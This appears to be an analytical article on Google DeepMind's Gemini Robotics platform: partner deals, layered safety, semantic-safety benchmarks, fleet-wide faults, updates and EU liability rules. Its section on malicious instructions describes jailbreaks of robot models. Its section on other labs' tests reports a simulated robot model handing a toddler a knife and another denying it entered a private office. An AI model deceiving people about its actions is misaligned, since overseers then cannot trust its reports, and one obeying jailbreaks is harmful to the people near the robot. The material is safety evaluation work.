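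Phones are also far more alike than robots. Nearly every Android phone has a touchscreen, a camera and a radio, and makers must pass Google's compatibility tests before they can install its apps, so developers can write one app for all of them. Robots have no such standard, so somebody has to collect recordings and test a controller for each design. Google spends almost nothing to support another Android phone, but supporting another humanoid may take its engineers weeks. Google DeepMind can do this for three partners, but serving three hundred would require a method that takes much less engineering time.

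The ER model comes closer to a standard interface. Byrne and Xia explain that ER 1.5 can call a VLA or any other function that a developer defines, so a maker can connect it to the commands its robot already accepts. This makes ER 1.5 easy to adopt but also to pair with another company's VLA.

The remaining difference is that Google DeepMind needs recordings from its partners' robots to improve the VLA, whereas Samsung's phones can run Android without sending Google any recordings. In principle everyone gains, since each maker contributes some data and gets back a model trained on all of it. Apptronik makes this case too, and promises that the data from Apollo 2 will give Apollo 3 unprecedented intelligence "out-of-the-box".

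Competition between the partners complicates the plan. Apptronik pays for a large building full of robots, and Boston Dynamics could benefit from the results. The customers may mind even more. Apollo 2 collects training data at Mercedes-Benz, while Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas. If recordings from both robots train one common model, data from Mercedes-Benz's production could help Atlas build Hyundais. In its Robot Park announcement, Apptronik doesn't explain who owns the recordings or whether Google DeepMind may use them in a model for a competitor.

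### Making both, or buying the model

Tesla and the Californian company Figure reject this division of labour. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025 and argued that a robot company cannot outsource its AI any more than it can outsource its hardware. There is a good engineering case for this. If a robot keeps dropping small screws, a company that makes both the robot and its model can add a sensor to the fingertip, collect new recordings and retrain the model without negotiating with anyone. All its recordings also come from the robot it plans to sell.

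Kavukcuoglu gave Google's general reply in September 2026, saying that its strength lies in models and that other companies can build the robots. Cardenas describes "a continuous learning loop" between Apptronik and Google DeepMind, in which robots work, collect data and improve with each cycle. Boston Dynamics' researchers are to work with Google DeepMind's at both companies' sites. These arrangements provide much of what Adcock wants from vertical integration, but they depend on close collaboration that is hard to repeat with every manufacturer.

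How much a company gains from a common model depends largely on how much data it can gather alone. Recordings from other robots help most when a machine has few of its own, so a start-up with fifty humanoids has a strong reason to use a common model. Tesla has less reason to, because it can collect recordings by putting robots in its own car factories.

A manufacturer that does want to buy a model has other suppliers. Nvidia releases its GR00T models for humanoids with open weights and earns its money from the chips that train and run them, which makes its business more like Android than Google's is. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up whose founders include former Google researchers, has also released some of its weights, and Skild AI of Pittsburgh is building what it calls an "omni-bodied" model for robots of any shape. Alphabet seems unsure who will win, since its investment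 fund CapitalG led a $600 million funding round for Physical Intelligence in November 2025.

Google DeepMind is relying on Gemini's general knowledge to compete with these rivals. That knowledge probably gives it the greatest advantage in planning, which the ER model handles. But the ER model is already available to everyone, including companies that use a competitor's VLA.

Robot makers also have reason to worry about relying on one supplier. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android, partly because Google made phone makers install its search engine and browser if they wanted its app store. Google also sells phones that compete with those companies' phones, and Kavukcuoglu hasn't ruled out a Google humanoid. Google has also left robotics before, when it sold Boston Dynamics and closed Everyday Robots.

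Google's partners have so far protected themselves by keeping other options. Boston Dynamics has the Robotics & AI Institute, and Apptronik has worked with Nvidia. Agile Robots has its own money, having raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.5 billion, according to Gasgoo. The on-device model also helps a little, because a robot running it will keep working if the connection to Google fails.

A robot maker's most useful protection would be a contract that lets it keep its recordings and use them freely. If it left Google, it would lose the VLA, but it could train Nvidia's or Physical Intelligence's model on the same recordings and recover many of its robots' skills. Without that right, it would have to collect new recordings when its robots were already at work in customers' factories.

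## Safety when many robots share a model

A robot maker that installs Gemini hands Google DeepMind part of the job of keeping people safe around its machines. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. With a common model, different companies look after different slices:

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
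|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, force and speed limits | Stops or slows the motors, whatever the model outputs | Robot maker |
| Low-level controller | Keeps the robot balanced and steers it away from collisions | Robot maker |
| VLA | Chooses the movement | Google DeepMind, and anyone who trains the model further |
| ER model | Judges what an instruction means, watches for people, asks for help | Google DeepMind, and the developer who writes its instructions |
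| Workplace rules | Set the fences, staff training and permitted tasks | The employer, often with the firm that installs the robot |

A robot's lowest-level safeguards work without interpreting the scene. A force limit, for example, stops an arm from crushing a hand even if the VLA has misidentified the hand as a sponge. But a robot can pour bleach into a drink without exceeding any limit on force or speed. Preventing that requires semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things and instructions mean, and only the AI models can provide it.

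The models are too slow to provide the other protections a robot needs. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so someone could come about two and a half metres closer to a Unitree G1 in the 1.6 seconds between the on-device model's plans. A faster system has to be able to interrupt those plans. On a humanoid, that system can't just cut the power, as it would on an arm bolted to the floor, because the robot would fall over, possibly onto the person.

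The ER model can help at longer range. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and had it resume work once the area was clear. Parada calls this kind of stop a key requirement in the standards for robots that work beside people. However, Google DeepMind warned that a similar feature in its 1.5 models was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

"Safety-rated" has a precise meaning under ISO 13849-1, which grades a safety function by how often it fails dangerously. Performance Level d, a grade common in industrial robots, allows less than one such failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A test with a few thousand questions can't establish a failure rate anywhere near that low, so a factory that uses ER 2 still needs a certified scanner or light curtain to detect people.

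A robot may also be less safe without a network connection. Google DeepMind recommends adding an ER model to its On-Device 2 model to handle semantic safety, but it offers ER 2 through an online service. A robot that loses its connection could therefore keep moving without the model that checks whether its actions are safe. The maker would have to stop the robot, limit it to harmless jobs or install another planner on board.

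### Tests of whether a model recognises danger

Google DeepMind measures semantic safety with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025), which introduced the first benchmark, notes that roboticists in 2009 dismissed Asimov's laws of robotics as impossible to program because they were in English. Models that can interpret English have removed that particular obstacle.

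The researchers generated undesirable situations from photographs of real scenes and from hospital reports of injuries, then checked whether a model's judgement of an action matched people's. They also gave models a "constitution", a written list of rules for robots, and used software to amend the rules when they produced bad answers. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people in 84.3% of cases. Not every disagreement would have led to an injury.

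ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025 with harder questions. One part tests whether a model can judge how severe an injury could be, another uses video in which a risk develops, and a third tests whether the model stays within the stated limits of a particular robot body, such as its reach or the force it may use. In a similar exercise on Google DeepMind's website, a model identified the danger of a shock to a child near an electrical outlet and put the last moment for intervening at 3.5 seconds.

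The robot's physical limits matter most for a common model. A crate that one humanoid lifts easily may tip another over, so the ER model has to apply different rules to the same scene. *ARC* (2026), a paper proposing a way to govern robots at work, reports that every leading model in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to combine a robot's physical limits with physics and images. Newer models have since replaced these, and Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 is better than its predecessor and other companies' models at following physical limits and detecting people.

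*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, also found that models did worse with images and video than with text. Small models, and those given little time to reason, usually did worse than large, slow ones. This trade-off is a problem for robots, which have to respond quickly and often have small computers. Extra training in reasoning about safety improved the models' results.

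ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests the ER model as the VLA's supervisor. The model must refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. If someone asks for a box from a high shelf and the robot can't see what is on top of it, asking the person may be a good response. Parada's announcement describes the benchmark without giving scores. *ARC* calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't certify a complete robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site.

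Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that safe task completion with Gemini Robotics 2.5 had risen by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. This measure is useful because it counts only tasks that the robot finishes safely, so a robot can't score well by standing still. But a factory manager would also need to know the completion rates themselves, since a rise of a third could mean going from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%.

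The manager would also need safety results for the type of robot in use. Hansen and Xu describe their stopping test on a humanoid but don't compare humanoids of different sizes. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 for collisions and quality of motion on specific robots, and it treats the risks of robots that walk or drive as outside that model's scope. These results don't establish that a safety score from one robot body holds for another. The ER model's information about bleach should carry over easily, but the distance it should treat as too close depends on the robot's reach and stopping distance.

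### Malicious instructions

A person may also try to make a robot do harm by using a jailbreak, an instruction worded to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark that tests whether robots resist unsafe requests presented as routine tasks.

On the same day, Google DeepMind reported 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, compared with 82% for ER 2. Reports differ on which model got the higher score. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) attributes it to Gemini 4 Argon, the model that builds simulated practice spaces, and adds that Google DeepMind didn't identify the score as a result on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. This account is the most specific, and it makes sense of the comparison because Argon and ER 2 can both read a request and refuse it in words, whereas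 a VLA outputs only movements. A robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 would benefit from this resistance only if Argon, or an equally resistant model, checked its instructions first.

The improvement is still large, with failures falling from 18% to 0.5%. But an attacker with many tries could succeed. If each of 200 attempts had an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 63% of the time. The attacker could then try the same wording on every other robot that uses the model.

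Tests of other companies' models suggest caution about any score based on written questions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulator. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often robots would fail in a home. But the results show that a model can know a rule and still break it because it has lost track of where it is or what it is holding.

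In September 2026, the research group Robocurve tested three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on real robot arms for its RoboHarm benchmark. It gave them five deliberately hazardous tasks over 300 trials. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Gemini was not tested, and a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do the damage. Popular AI concluded that machines need hard limits of their own. This is sound advice for makers using Gemini too, because even a 99.5% rate leaves some requests for the lower layers to catch.

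### One fault in every robot

Suppose ten makers each have 1,000 robots in use, and any model has a 1% chance each year of developing a serious defect. If the makers use ten separate models that fail independently, the chance that a defect affects at least one fleet in a given year is about 10%. If they all use the same model, the chance falls to 1%, but a defect would affect all 10,000 robots. In both cases, an average of 100 robots are affected each year.

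Whether the common model is worse therefore depends on whether 10,000 faulty robots do more than ten times the harm of 1,000. They may not when the harm is minor injuries, but they probably would in a warehouse network or a country's car plants, because customers couldn't switch to another maker's robots while waiting for a repair. If harm grew with the square of the number of robots hit at once, the common model would need a yearly defect rate of about 0.1%, instead of 1%, to do no more harm on average than separate models.

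Sharing a model might make robots safer. Ten makers sharing one model can pay for more testing than each could alone, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes software that Google DeepMind is developing to search continuously for weaknesses in its robotics models. A large fleet also exposes rare faults sooner. If each robot works 4,000 hours a year, a fault that occurs once in a million robot-hours would appear about every three months in a fleet of 1,000, and about every nine days in a fleet of 10,000. Engineers could then fix it for every maker, including those whose robots had never shown it.

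The example also exaggerates the contrast between separate and shared models. Separate models can fail in the same way if their developers trained them on the same public recordings or built them on the same open model. Differences in bodies and controllers can also make robots with a shared model fail differently. If the ER model misreads a warning label, every robot that relies on it is likely to make the same mistake, but a fault in how the VLA closes five fingers won't affect a robot with two-fingered grippers.

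Differences between robots' bodies make the shared model harder to fix. An update that improves one hand's grip could make another hand perform worse, so Google DeepMind would have to test each update on every body that uses the model.

### Getting a repair to the robots

An update can also cause a shared fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to restart or repair many computers by hand, which took days. A faulty robot update could spread as quickly and take as long to repair, and because robots can be heavy, their failures could also injure people.

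The usual precaution is to send an update to a few robots first, watch them, and then send it to the rest. Google could do this easily with a model that runs in its data centres, and could also withdraw a bad version for everyone at once. Each robot maker may want a say in the timing so that it can test the new version on its own robot before customers get it.

On-device copies are harder to repair. In its description of On-Device 2, Google DeepMind doesn't explain how new versions reach robots already at work. Some factories keep their machines off the internet, so a technician may have to install the update. Even a connected robot may use weights that its maker has trained further, and Google can't replace those with a repaired general model without losing the extra training. Somebody has to repeat that training and test the result, and until then the robot either keeps the fault or stays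 out of service.

A maker could reduce the delay by keeping its examples and a fixed set of safety tests for each robot. It would also need a contract that sets how quickly Google must report serious defects, including those other makers find.

### Who answers for an accident

A humanoid turning with a crate in a car plant could hit a technician for several reasons. The ER model might wrongly judge the area clear, or the VLA might swing the crate too wide. The maker's controller might brake late, or the plant's managers might have removed a barrier to save space. An investigator would need records from several companies to tell these causes apart, and each company would have a reason to blame another company's part of the system.

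New EU product liability rules will make it easier for injured people to claim against the model's supplier. The rules cover products that come on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the robot's manufacturer and the manufacturer of a defective component, and if both are liable, can recover the full amount from either. The companies then divide the cost between themselves. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by software updates under their control, or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The employer's liability depends mostly on national law.

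The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, mainly regulates the company that sells the finished robot, which must assess the risks and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. An independent body must be involved if a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, so makers have a reason to leave the emergency stop and speed limits to conventional electronics. Anyone who makes a substantial change after the sale, including a digital one, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A robot maker that expects regular VLA updates should therefore plan for them in its original assessment.

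For most factory robots, the Machinery Regulation will matter before the EU AI Act does. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

International standards set out the engineering requirements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for the industrial robot and another for the complete installation, including its tools and surroundings, so an arm that is acceptable with a soft gripper may be unacceptable with a blade. ISO has also started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. On the day Gemini Robotics 2 came out, Reichwein (2026), founder of the company AI², argued in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer* that capabilities and the revised safety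 framework were moving in opposite directions. Reichwein has identified a real problem for the Android plan. On-Device 2 can learn a new body in hours, but the maker still has to establish that this body is safe in the place where it will work.

Google's terms place much of the responsibility on users. They must use discretion before putting ER 2 into production, commercial or public settings. The terms forbid safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transportation, and any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause "death, personal injury, or property damage". Read literally, that could rule out a humanoid carrying metal parts near people in a car plant. An ER model took part in the Mercedes-Benz trial on working production lines, so either partners have different terms or Google interprets the wording narrowly. A maker planning to sell such robots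 would want written confirmation from Google that the terms allow this use.

The rules on military use are less settled. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot companies, including Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Google's principles included a promise not to develop AI for weapons until the company removed it in February 2025. The 2022 pledge binds only the companies that signed it, so if many more makers adopt Gemini, a common rule on weapons would have to come from Google's contracts or governments.
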